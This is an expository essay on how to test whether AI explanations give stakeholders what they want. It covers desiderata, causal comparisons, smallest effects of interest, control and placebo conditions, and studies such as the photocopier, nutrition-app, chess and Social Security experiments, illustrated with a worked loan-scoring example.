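# Testing whether an explanation of an AI system gives stakeholders what they wanted from it

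## What is being tested: explanations, stakeholders and what they want

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on making AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. An explanation might be a ranking of the factors that most influenced a decision, a statement of what would have changed the result, a coloured map of the parts of an image that mattered, or a paragraph of plain text. People usually want an explanation for some further purpose, such as judging how far to trust a system, checking whether it treats people fairly, or challenging a decision that went against them. Researchers can test whether a given explanation serves that purpose.

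Suppose a loan officer at a bank refuses a woman a loan after a scoring model gives her application a low score. She receives a note explaining that her debts are high for her income and that her short credit history counted against her. How could we tell whether the note helped her? She might find it clear but still have no idea whether the bank treated her fairly. She might feel better about the refusal without having learned anything true about it. Or she might notice that the bank has recorded a debt she paid off last year, ask for a review and get the loan. That looks like a real benefit, but it came from the note only if she would otherwise have missed the error.

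In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) ask how we know whether an AI system's explanation of how it works is successful. To answer that, we first have to know what the explanation was for, which depends on who asked for it.

### Who wants what

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "desideratum" (plural "desiderata") for anything a person wants from an AI system, whether that is an interest, a goal, an expectation, a need or a demand. It calls the people who have these wants the system's stakeholders and sorts them into five classes.

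| Stakeholder | In the loan case | Typical desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| User | The loan officer who works with the score | A usable system; trust that matches its reliability |
| Developer | The engineers who built the model | Checking that it works as intended; better performance |
| Affected party | The applicant | Fair and ethical treatment |
| Deployer | The manager who brought the model into the bank | Acceptance by staff; compliance with the law |
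| Regulator | The lawyers, ethicists and politicians who set the rules | Trustworthy systems; someone to hold accountable for mistakes |

The applicant is not a "user" in this scheme because she never interacts with the system, although people might call her one in everyday speech. The classes can overlap, and Langer and colleagues say their list may be incomplete.

The division matters for testing because the same explanation can satisfy one class of stakeholders and disappoint another, so a test must specify both the stakeholder and the desideratum. Langer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent to participants but less acceptable. That result would satisfy a regulator who wanted transparency, but not a company that wanted people to accept its hiring software. Not every desideratum deserves to be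 satisfied, either. A job applicant may want to know exactly why she scored badly on a selection test, but an answer detailed enough to satisfy her might let the next applicant game the test.

The paper collects 29 desiderata from a search of more than 100 publications, including acceptance, accountability, usefulness and verification. The list has no separate entry for the ability to contest a decision, which may be what a refused applicant wants most. The closest entry is accountability, which the paper assigns to regulators.

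### From method to satisfaction

Langer and colleagues describe a chain of steps from the software that produces an explanation to the applicant getting what she wanted. It begins with an explainability approach, which is any method for extracting explanatory information from a system and presenting it to someone. For the loan model, this could be a program that estimates how much each item in the application raised or lowered the score. The approach yields information, in this case the estimates and the note that the bank writes from them. The applicant reads the note, and if it suits her, she understands the model or this score better. Her understanding then affects how far her desideratum is satisfied.

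Understanding is central to the model. The paper describes it largely in terms of a mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works, which helps her predict what it will do. Researchers can test that picture directly, for instance by asking the applicant what score the bank's model would give someone with her income and half her debts. If she can't say, she may have learned less from the note than she thinks.

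How much a person understands from information depends on the context. Technical detail that helps an experienced developer can confuse a novice, and a loan officer with four minutes per file will take in less than one with an hour. Context also affects how much that understanding matters. Langer and colleagues suggest that understanding may improve perceived fairness only slightly when the outcome is favourable, but considerably more when it is unfavourable. If they are right, a bank that tested its notes on successful applicants could find no effect and wrongly drop a note that would have helped the people it refused.

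Hoffman and colleagues had already proposed a shorter version of this chain, in which a good explanation improves the user's mental model, and the better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance with the system. They rightly present this sequence as a hypothesis. The later paper keeps the sequence but allows any stakeholder's desideratum as the end point, in place of trust and performance.

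*Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (Speith, Speith and colleagues, 2023) applies the same model to microchips. It adopts a definition under which a system is explainable to a person, in some respect and some context, if someone or something can give her information that enables her to understand that respect. The definition requires only understanding, and the paper describes desiderata as "downstream". A loan model can therefore be fully explainable under this definition while its explanations give nobody what they wanted.

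Better understanding can even have the opposite of the hoped-for effect. A loan officer who knows little about the scoring model may trust it because she has never seen it fail. Once she learns that it handles self-employed applicants badly, she can better judge how far to trust it, and she trusts it less. Langer and colleagues describe this pattern and count the fall in trust as a loss. But they define the aim in their table of desiderata as "appropriate" trust, and by that definition the explanation was supposed to produce a well-founded fall.

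### Having a property and being able to tell

The case of the loan officer depends on a distinction used throughout the paper. A desideratum is *substantially* satisfied when the system, or its use, actually has the wanted property, as when the lending decisions are fair. It is *epistemically* satisfied when the stakeholder can tell whether, and how far, the system has that property. Explanations mainly affect epistemic satisfaction, because they work by changing what people understand.

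Sometimes the two increase together. Suppose the loan officer wants to keep her autonomy, so that she makes the decision herself instead of just following the score. An explanation of the score helps her see how much room the system leaves for her own judgment, which is the epistemic part. It also gives her reasons that she can weigh, accept or overrule, and understanding them lets her decide more autonomously, which is much of what she wanted.

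Ethical compliance is different. Suppose a regulator wants the loan model to meet certain ethical standards, and the explanation gives her enough information to conclude, correctly, that it doesn't. She is satisfied epistemically, but the model is no more ethical than before. The explanation can reveal the fault, but fixing it is a separate step that takes other people and usually a change to the system. Langer and colleagues say that the two kinds of satisfaction are only loosely correlated here.

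A tester who ignores the distinction can wrongly fail an explanation or wrongly pass it. An explanation meant to help applicants judge whether the bank's decisions are fair can succeed even if the decisions remain just as unfair. If the purpose was to make the decisions fairer, it is not enough for applicants to learn how unfair they are. Applicants' feelings are a poor test of either purpose, because a good explanation of an unfair decision should leave them less content. An applicant's feeling that the bank treated her fairly does not show that it did, or that she could tell if it had not.

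### What it means for satisfaction to change

The paper's central practical proposal, which follows from the chain, is that if an explanation process does not change how far a desideratum is satisfied, the approach behind it might be unsuitable for that desideratum in that context. Langer and colleagues suggest finding this out through stakeholder feedback or empirical investigation. They are right to say only "might", because the fault may lie at another step in the chain. For example, a sound method's output can be presented in a badly written note. The conclusion is also limited to the desideratum and context tested, so a method that does nothing for applicants who want to contest a refusal may still help engineers who want to debug the model.

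Saying that the note changed the applicant's ability to judge her refusal is a causal claim. It compares how well she can judge the decision with the note, Y₁, to how well she could have judged it over the same period had she received the refusal without the note, Y₀. The effect of the note on her is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both values, since she either got the note or did not. Researchers can estimate an average effect by comparing people who received the explanation with similar people who did not.

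Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose that 100 refused applicants receive the note, and 60 of them can then say correctly whether the refusal rested on an error in their file. Of 100 comparable applicants who receive a bare refusal, 55 can do the same, because they phoned the bank or looked up their own credit records. The note has then added about 5 correct judgments per 100 people. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone could have given a very different result. If 40 of them could judge correctly on the day of the refusal, the note would have seemed to add 20 correct judgments, although most of that rise came from their own inquiries. The 5 is also a net figure, so the note could have helped 12 people and confused 7.

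Langer and colleagues do not apply this standard throughout. When they describe how to evaluate an approach already in use, they write that the explanation process was successful if the relevant desiderata are satisfied. That does not follow, because the applicants' desideratum might have been satisfied without any explanation, as it was for the 55. Testing for change is stricter than testing for satisfaction, and it is the better test.

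Medicine has long required the stricter test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that no pharmaceutical company would distribute a new drug without clinical trials, however firmly it believed in the underlying biology. The comparison also applies to the causal point, since patients who recover after taking a drug might have recovered without it.

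### How often anyone has checked

Researchers had rarely tested most of the benefits that the literature attributes to explanations. Langer and colleagues list 29 desiderata in a table, with the publications that connect each one to explainability, and mark which publications investigated the connection empirically. The table has 507 entries, counting a publication once for every desideratum it appears under. In 468 of them (92%), the publication asserts the benefit without investigating it empirically. Of the other 39 entries, 20 report supporting evidence, 10 report mixed results and 9 report inconclusive results.

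Researchers had tested the claims about trust and fairness somewhat more often than the rest, but with weaker results. For trust, 67 sources assert a benefit without testing it and 11 tested for one; 2 of the 11 found supporting evidence, 3 had mixed results and 6 were inconclusive. For fairness, 31 sources assert a benefit without testing it and 3 tested for one, all with mixed results. The table dates from 2021, and some of its untested entries are reviews or conceptual papers, which would not be expected to include experiments. Still, a reader who saw the claim that explanations build trust repeated in dozens of sources could easily have assumed that someone had shown it to be true.

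Later counts cover far more papers, and they disagree about the size of the gap. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. That share is almost certainly too low, because the search terms covered tests, trials, evaluations and interviews but left out the word "study", and so would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". The team notes that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%.

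*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, using a different method. The researchers had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and answer a fixed list of questions about each. About 11% of the papers claimed to include a user study. In smaller samples from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, both from 2025, the share was 19% to 20%. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but so small a check is weak evidence for the 11% figure in particular. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. About one paper in ten is a fair estimate for mainstream machine learning, and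 the 0.7% figure needs its caveats whenever it is repeated.

The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project, 20 of whom had wanted to enhance trust. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, 4 of the 34 mentioned a user study, and 15 said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 26 said the methods had helped moderately or significantly with their goals, and they may well be right, though hardly any of them had tested the explanations with users.

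A test on people does not necessarily measure a change either. Many of the evaluations that Suh and colleagues read only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously defective one. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) examines 607 papers that contain user studies and finds that most fall short on basic points of method, including comparison with a baseline or with a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no relevant information. Without such a comparison, a study can record how people responded to an explanation, but it has no estimate of Y₀ to subtract.

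## Stating the desideratum so that it can fail a test

"The explanation should build trust" is a common aim, but as worded, no result could count against it. Suppose a bank shows its loan officers explanations of its scoring model. If the officers then report more confidence in the model, the bank can say the aim was met. If they report less, it can say the explanations taught them proper caution. If nothing changes, it can say they already trusted the model as much as it deserved. A testable version must specify whose trust is at issue, in which decision, what observation would reveal it, which way it should move and by how much. Researchers need to settle these details before they see the data, because afterwards almost any result will seem to fit.

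### Whose desideratum, and in which decision

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field has never agreed on whom explanations are for, what they should achieve or how to measure their success. They make users' trust the primary objective. A single test can also use trust as its objective, provided it specifies what the user trusts the system to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls this expected behaviour the "contract"; examples include predicting accurately and not discriminating by race. A loan officer might trust the model to rank salaried applicants but not self-employed ones, and a question about her trust "in the model" would miss that difference.

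The test also needs a decision that the explanation could change. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that an algorithm's output of "no" may be a reason for refusing a loan but usually explains nothing. One of their conditions for a practical explanation is that it enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. In the loan example, the officer can approve or decline the application, and the applicant can accept a refusal or ask for a review.

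In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) set out what a study must specify before researchers can judge a participant's choice good or bad. The study must define the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information on offer and its relation to those states, and a rule that scores each action in each state. Participants must know enough of this that a perfectly rational person in their place could work out the best choice. In one of the paper's examples, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. If nobody tells them how heavily a delay counts against them, a cautious participant and a bold one will choose differently for reasons unrelated to the information they saw. The team reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions,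 only 10 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition.

### What would count as satisfaction

Langer and colleagues divide the desideratum of trust into a substantial side, the officer's actual trust in the system, and an epistemic side, her ability to judge how far to trust it. A bank that wants her to have this ability has to observe her judgments instead of asking how confident she feels.

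This choice also affects how to interpret a failure. If stakeholders already understand the system well enough and the desideratum is still unsatisfied, Langer and colleagues conclude that no explainability approach can provide what is missing. A hypothesis that the bank's notes will make lending fairer should therefore specify who is supposed to act on what the notes reveal.

The hypothesis also needs to specify what will be observed. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which they show by relying on a system when something is at stake. The two can differ. In *Examining correlation between trust and transparency with explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), a trust questionnaire did not match the model's measured influence on people's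 decisions. If a hypothesis about "trust" names neither measure, a favorable result on either one could be taken as confirming it.

### Which direction is good

Direction is the hardest choice because it depends on how much trust the system deserves, which the researcher may not know.

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, call the claim that explainability is a suitable means of facilitating trust the "explainability-trust hypothesis". They suggest three reasons why an explanation might not raise trust: the person already trusts the system completely, the explanation reveals a problem with the system, or the person cannot understand or use the explanation. Only the last is clearly a failure of the explanation, since its purpose may be to lower trust when there is good reason to. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023)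 similarly argues that explanations can show people when to trust a prediction and when not to, and that researchers who link explainability to more trust have attended only to the first use.

Suppose the bank's model gives a passing score to 100 applicants but ignores missed rent payments, which the officers can see in the files. Sixty files show no missed rent and 40 do, and the score is much less reliable for those 40 applicants. A note beside each score lists the factors the model used, so an attentive officer could notice that rent is not among them. Here are two invented results that a study of the note might produce.

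| Officers approve | Score alone | Score and note, result A | Score and note, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean files (of 60) | 54 (90%) | 57 (95%) | 54 (90%) |
| Files with missed rent (of 40) | 20 (50%) | 26 (65%) | 10 (25%) |
| All files | 74% | 83% | 64% |
| Gap between the two kinds of file | 40 points | 30 points | 65 points |

The rival hypotheses here are that the note will increase officers' trust in the score and that it will help them trust good advice and not bad advice. In result A, officers follow the score more often but distinguish less well between good and bad advice, which supports the first hypothesis and counts against the second. Result B supports the second and counts against the first. If the study had used only clean files, a rise in approvals would have fitted both hypotheses.

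Miller therefore asks researchers to vary the system's trustworthiness deliberately, for example by adding noise to a classifier, and to measure trust at each level. He says it is meaningless to find that one technique produces more trust than another if nobody knows how trustworthy the system was. Sokol and Vogt (2024) note in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that the quality of the explained model can skew evaluation results, and that researchers rarely acknowledge this. In the 2021 experiment on transparency, insight into the model increased the model's influence even where its results were totally incorrect. This confirms that transparency can raise trust, but it also shows that the added trust can work against appropriate reliance.

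*Formalizing Trust* adds the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the system can do would change the trust. A polished interface might persuade officers to trust a model that happens to be good. This wouldn't harm them, but their trust would be unwarranted because they would have trusted a bad model just as readily.

### Should trust be the goal at all?

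Kästner and colleagues propose that engineers prioritize trustworthiness. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly in that context and she would be justified in believing that it does. An accurate explanation can meet the second condition by supplying the justification, even if she never comes to hold the belief.

Their practical argument is that designers have much more control over how a system works than over a person's attitude, which also depends on marketing, past experience and friends' opinions. They also argue that an untrustworthy system, such as a racist risk assessment in a court, does damage whether or not people trust it. Finally, trust in a faulty system is unlikely to last, whereas a system that works well may earn more trust over time.

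The case for acceptance starts with the risk that people will reject a good system. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) repeats the warning that people will not use a model they do not trust, and *Contextual Trust* (2023) quotes a similar premise about accepting what algorithms prescribe. Langer and colleagues write that the worst case for deployers is that users reject a system that works appropriately and it never gets used. This weakens the moral argument for putting trustworthiness first. Loan applicants do not benefit from a sound model that every officer ignores, and they are worse off if the officers make worse decisions without it.

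But the deployers' argument gives a good reason to want more acceptance of a model only if the model is "appropriately working". Acceptance is thus a legitimate desideratum if the hypothesis states this condition and the study checks it. Some deployers may want their product accepted whether or not it works properly, as both Kästner and colleagues and *Formalizing Trust* recognise. They can test for that too, but should report the result as persuasion.

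Kästner and colleagues describe the link between explanations and trustworthiness as a theoretical point, since whether a belief would be justified is a question for epistemology. They are right about the general link, but this note gives this officer good grounds only if it is accurate and she can follow it, and researchers can test both.

### The most an explanation could achieve

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can ask how much room for improvement the decision leaves. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. They define the decision by its actions *a*, the unknown state *s*, a payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) for each combination, and the probability of each state. They then calculate what a perfectly rational decision-maker would earn with and without the information about each case, *x*:

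- R₀ = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)], the expected payoff from the single best action for everyone;
- R = E[maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]], the expected payoff from choosing the best action for each case in light of *x*.

The difference, R − R₀, is the theoretical value of the information.

For the same 100 applicants, assume that a repaid loan earns the bank £1,000, a default costs it £3,000 and a refusal earns nothing. Of the 60 applicants with clean files, 57 would repay, as would 20 of the 40 with missed rent. Approving everyone earns 77 × £1,000 − 23 × £3,000 = £8,000, or £80 per application, which is better than refusing everyone. Approving only the applicants with clean files earns 57 × £1,000 − 3 × £3,000 = £48,000, or £480 per application. The information in the files is therefore worth at most £400 per application.

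The officers already capture some of that. A clean file earns £800 on average, and a file with missed rent loses £1,000. With the score alone, officers approve 54 clean files and 20 with missed rent. If they pick at random within each group, these approvals bring in £43,200 − £20,000 = £23,200, or £232 per application. No explanation drawn from the file and the score can add more than the remaining £248. Result B would raise earnings by £100, to £332 per application. Result A would lower them to £196, even though officers would follow the model more often.

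The paper also proves that an explanation calculated from the case information and the model's prediction cannot help a perfectly rational person who already has both. Anyone who expects it to help assumes that real people miss some of the information they have, as the officers do when they overlook that the score leaves out rent. For the same reason, the limit depends on the decision and is the same for every explanation method.

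The accuracy of the limit depends on the data used to calculate it. An officer who has met the applicant may know things that are not in the file, so the true limit may be higher. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether people's own decisions add useful information to the recorded facts. The bank also needs to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, because it never observes this.

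Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They did poorly on their own. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. Those explanations contained almost no useful information that people's unaided answers didn't already reflect, and Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the failure. That is a slight overstatement, because by their own reasoning an explanation with no new information can still help people make better use of the text.

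### How much change matters

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest change that would justify using the explanation. Researchers set it before seeing the data and can later use an equivalence test to check whether the effect is too small to matter. Explainability researchers usually don't specify this figure. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) found that surveys widely accept appropriate trust as a criterion, but that none gave a threshold for it.

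Medical researchers face the same problem when they plan trials, and *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial* identifies seven ways of choosing the figure. The health-economic method, which weighs benefits against costs, suits the loan officers' case. If producing the note, checking it and having an officer read it costs the bank £20 per application, the note must save at least that much. The bank loses £1,000 on each approved file with missed rent, so the note covers its cost if officers approve two fewer of these files per 100 applications. That would lower their approval rate for such files from 50% to 45%, so the smallest effect of interest is 5 percentage points, provided that they approve clean files as often as before. If the room for improvement had been £15 instead of £248, the bank could have dropped the note without running a study.

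Money is a poor guide when the benefit is something a person experiences. In *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Anvari and Lakens look for the smallest change on a scale at which people say they feel different. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* uses an earlier estimate of this kind, which put the smallest important difference in well-being at about 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. American adults have about five hours of leisure a day, so an hour of play would have to change well-being by about 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06 points before an average person could notice the result of changing how much they play.

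Researchers can also ask a panel of stakeholders how large a difference would matter. *Exploring perceptions of meaningfulness in visual representations of bivariate relationships* relays the advice that the difference should be realistic and important to the people concerned. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials for setting a smallest effect of interest, and most of them were able to set one.

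Whatever the method, readers should be able to check the reasoning, as Anvari et al. argue in *Not all effects are indispensable*. The bank's £20, for example, depends on officers continuing to read the notes after the first month, and a sceptic should be able to see and test that assumption. Stating the figure in ordinary units also helps. The study plan behind *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a paper on reviews of computer code, set one threshold at an odds ratio of 1.15, and the paper explains that anything smaller would change the share in question by less than one percentage point.

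### Who sets the standard

A panel can say how much change matters, but someone must also decide what counts as satisfaction. Langer and colleagues mention several routes, including stakeholders' own reports, interviews with experts and minimum legal standards. These can conflict, as when an applicant thinks a legal refusal is unfair. Mathematical definitions do not settle the matter. *Formalizing Trust* observes that several formal measures of fairness exist, each capturing a different aspect, and that no solution can satisfy them all.

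It makes sense for the stakeholder to say what she wants, the law to set a minimum that her wishes cannot lower, and the researcher to translate the result into a measure. The researcher should not quietly substitute something easier to measure, such as satisfaction with the wording of the note. She also should not score participants by a rule she has kept from them. Hullman and colleagues warn that this leaves it unclear what problem the participants thought they were solving.

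Some desiderata are morally or legally unjustified. Langer and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants an autonomous car to put her own survival first in an accident, which may be neither morally nor legally justifiable. Researchers should not count satisfying such a wish as a success, though they may still need to measure it. Often part of the wish is justified. An applicant is not entitled to learn how to fool the model, but she can reasonably ask for enough information to find a mistake in her file. Researchers can then turn the unjustified part into a safeguard by failing any explanation that helps people fool the model, however well it helps them find mistakes.

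### The loan case as three hypotheses

For trust, the stakeholder is the loan officer, who wants to know when to follow the score. The hypothesis is that officers who see the note will have an approval rate at least 5 percentage points lower for files with missed rent, and no lower for clean files, than officers who see only the score. The measure is their decisions on a fixed set of files. If approvals rise for both kinds of file, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the officers say they trust the model more.

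For fairness, the stakeholder is the refused applicant, who wants to tell whether the bank treated her fairly. Suppose a panel of past applicants and consumer advisers agrees that a refusal is unfair if someone with the same finances at another address would have got the loan. Participants learn this standard and then judge a set of refusals, half unfair. The hypothesis is that participants who read the notes will judge more refusals correctly than those who see the refusals without them. The smallest effect of interest is 10 percentage points, the smallest gain that the panel thought would justify reading an extra page. Higher fairness ratings for every refusal would not support the hypothesis.

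For contestability, the stakeholder is an applicant whose refusal rests on an error. She wants the decision put right, which is a substantial desideratum. The hypothesis is that more of these applicants will get the error corrected within 30 days if their refusal comes with the note. Suppose that the note costs £3 per refusal, including the extra reviews that find nothing, that 50 in every 1,000 refusals rest on an error, and that the panel values each correction at £600. The notes for 1,000 refusals cost £3,000, so they must produce at least five more corrections among those 50 applicants, which again makes the smallest effect of interest 10 percentage points.

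## Choosing what to compare the explanation with

All three loan hypotheses compare the bank's note with the same score or refusal without a note. A difference would show that adding the note had an effect, but not that its content was responsible, because a polite but empty paragraph might have had the same effect. The control condition, which is what the comparison group sees in place of the explanation, therefore determines which claim a result can support.

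| Control condition | What officers in the control group see | Claim that a difference can support |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The file | The score and the note together change decisions |
| AI advice without explanation | The file and the score | Adding the note changes decisions |
| Placebic explanation | The file, the score and a note with no relevant information | The note's content changes decisions |
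| Same facts in another form | The file, the score and the note's facts as a table | The wording or layout changes decisions |
| Rival explanation | The file, the score and a note from another method | One note works better than the other |
| Misleading explanation | The file, a wrong score and a persuasive note defending it | Officers can tell a sound explanation from an unsound one |

### From no AI to a rival explanation

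A control group without any AI tests the score and the note together, which is rarely enough. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants chose between two options with no AI, with AI predictions, or with predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. If the researchers had compared only the first and last groups, they could easily have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the predictions.

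Mohseni et al. found in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) that most studies use a control group that gets no explanation. This is the right comparison for a bank that already has the model and is deciding whether to add an explanatory note, and it can reveal large benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared domain experts who worked with unexplained AI to experts whose AI came with heatmaps, which highlight the areas that mattered to a prediction. In a manufacturing task, the heatmaps cut the median error rate to a fifth of what it was with unexplained AI. This is good evidence that the heatmaps were worth adding, but it doesn't show whether the experts used the information in them or just looked more carefully because something was highlighted.

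Giving the control group the same facts in another form tests presentation alone. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, came close to this design. They asked language models, standing in for human readers, to judge how far off forecasts of a household's electricity use were. These judges received figures for how much each factor had raised or lowered the forecast, and statistics on the forecasting model's past accuracy. They were right 41.7% of the time without a prose account of the same figures and 39.2% of the time with one. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out some benefit or harm from the prose, and the judges were not human, so the design is more useful here than the result. A bank could run a cleaner version by giving one group of officers the note's facts as a paragraph and another group the same facts as a table.

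Comparing two explanations can show which is better, but both may be worse than giving no explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, avoided this problem by comparing groups that saw one of four kinds of explanation with a group that saw only the AI's answer. Each group had 25 people, who judged answers to eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The AI had answered four of them correctly.

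| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the full reasoning text and the arguments for and against produced the same gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, and the same overall accuracy, 60.4%. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People shown those arguments did accept wrong answers least often, about 7 points less than the answer-only group. But each figure rests on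 roughly 100 judgments, so the standard error of that difference is also about 7 points, and chance could easily have produced it.

### The placebo problem

The idea of a placebic explanation comes from a photocopier experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use the copier in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

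| People who agreed | Request alone | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

This result is less certain than in popular accounts, which often treat it as proof that any "because" will do. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalculated the figures in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). With both kinds of favour combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. For small favours alone, the difference is 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is stronger evidence but comes from 30 people. Folkes's partial replication in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), which used somewhat different wording, did not reproduce the result. According to Gelman, the original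 team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. If so, a placebo explanation might work on someone choosing a film and fail on someone who has just been refused a mortgage.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a fictional mother with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed their details because the algorithm required them. The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app calculated calories and nutritional values and showed how certain it was. Two of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 in the placebic group and all 10 in the group with real explanations.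 For lunch, the app recommended a salad, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them statistically because the groups were so small. Their placebo also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. Any effect of the placebo could therefore have come from the promise as well as from the mere presence of text.

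### The chess study

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, set out to show that comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test. They recruited online workers who knew the rules of chess and gave them up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. During practice, people who made a wrong move saw the move that the AI recommended. One group saw only that move. A second group also got a placebic explanation, which told them something they already knew, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third group also got what the researchers call an actionable explanation, which contains relevant and potentially new information, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Nobody got help on the test puzzles. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment tested the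 content of explanations, not a method for generating them.

In all, 108 people attempted practice puzzles, 97 attempted test puzzles and 96 answered the final survey about satisfaction. The researchers then discarded attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, which left test scores from 70 people. Scores were higher for people who used fewer moves and less time. The researchers had five hypotheses:

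| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| H1. Placebic explanations are more satisfying than none | No significant difference | No |
| H2. Placebic and actionable explanations do not differ in satisfaction | No significant difference | Yes, according to the researchers |
| H3. Actionable explanations improve test scores more than no explanations | 0.129 against 0.110, not significant | No |
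| H4. Actionable explanations improve test scores more than placebic ones | 0.129 against 0.102, significant (p = 0.024) | Yes |
| H5. People see more explanatory power in actionable explanations | No significant difference (p = 0.213) | No |

The result for H4 is the most useful. People who had read informative explanations played better afterwards than people who had read empty ones, and the survey did not detect this difference. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the p-value, because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts after people had seen their explanations, which may have made the groups less comparable.

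The evidence for H2 is weaker. The study found no difference in satisfaction between groups of 32 and 35 people, but it would take an equivalence test to show that the groups were equally satisfied. The failure of H1 also counts against the study's premise that almost any explanation would please people more than none. Shymanski and colleagues found no sign of this in their data.

The same team ran a larger experiment with the equivalence tests that the first one lacked. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people, 63 per group, to choose the best ages at which to claim Social Security, the American state pension. The average error in the test was 2.87 years with no explanations (N), 3.05 with placebic ones (P) and 2.52 with actionable ones (E). The total effect of the actionable explanations splits into two parts:

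N − E = (P − E) + (N − P)
0.35 = 0.53 − 0.18

The informative content made a statistically significant difference: people with actionable explanations were 0.53 years more accurate than people with placebic ones. The placebic group was 0.18 years less accurate than the group with no explanations, but this difference was not significant, and an equivalence test indicated that the two groups were within half a year of each other. The 0.35-year advantage of actionable explanations over no explanations narrowly missed significance, although people with actionable explanations earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups.

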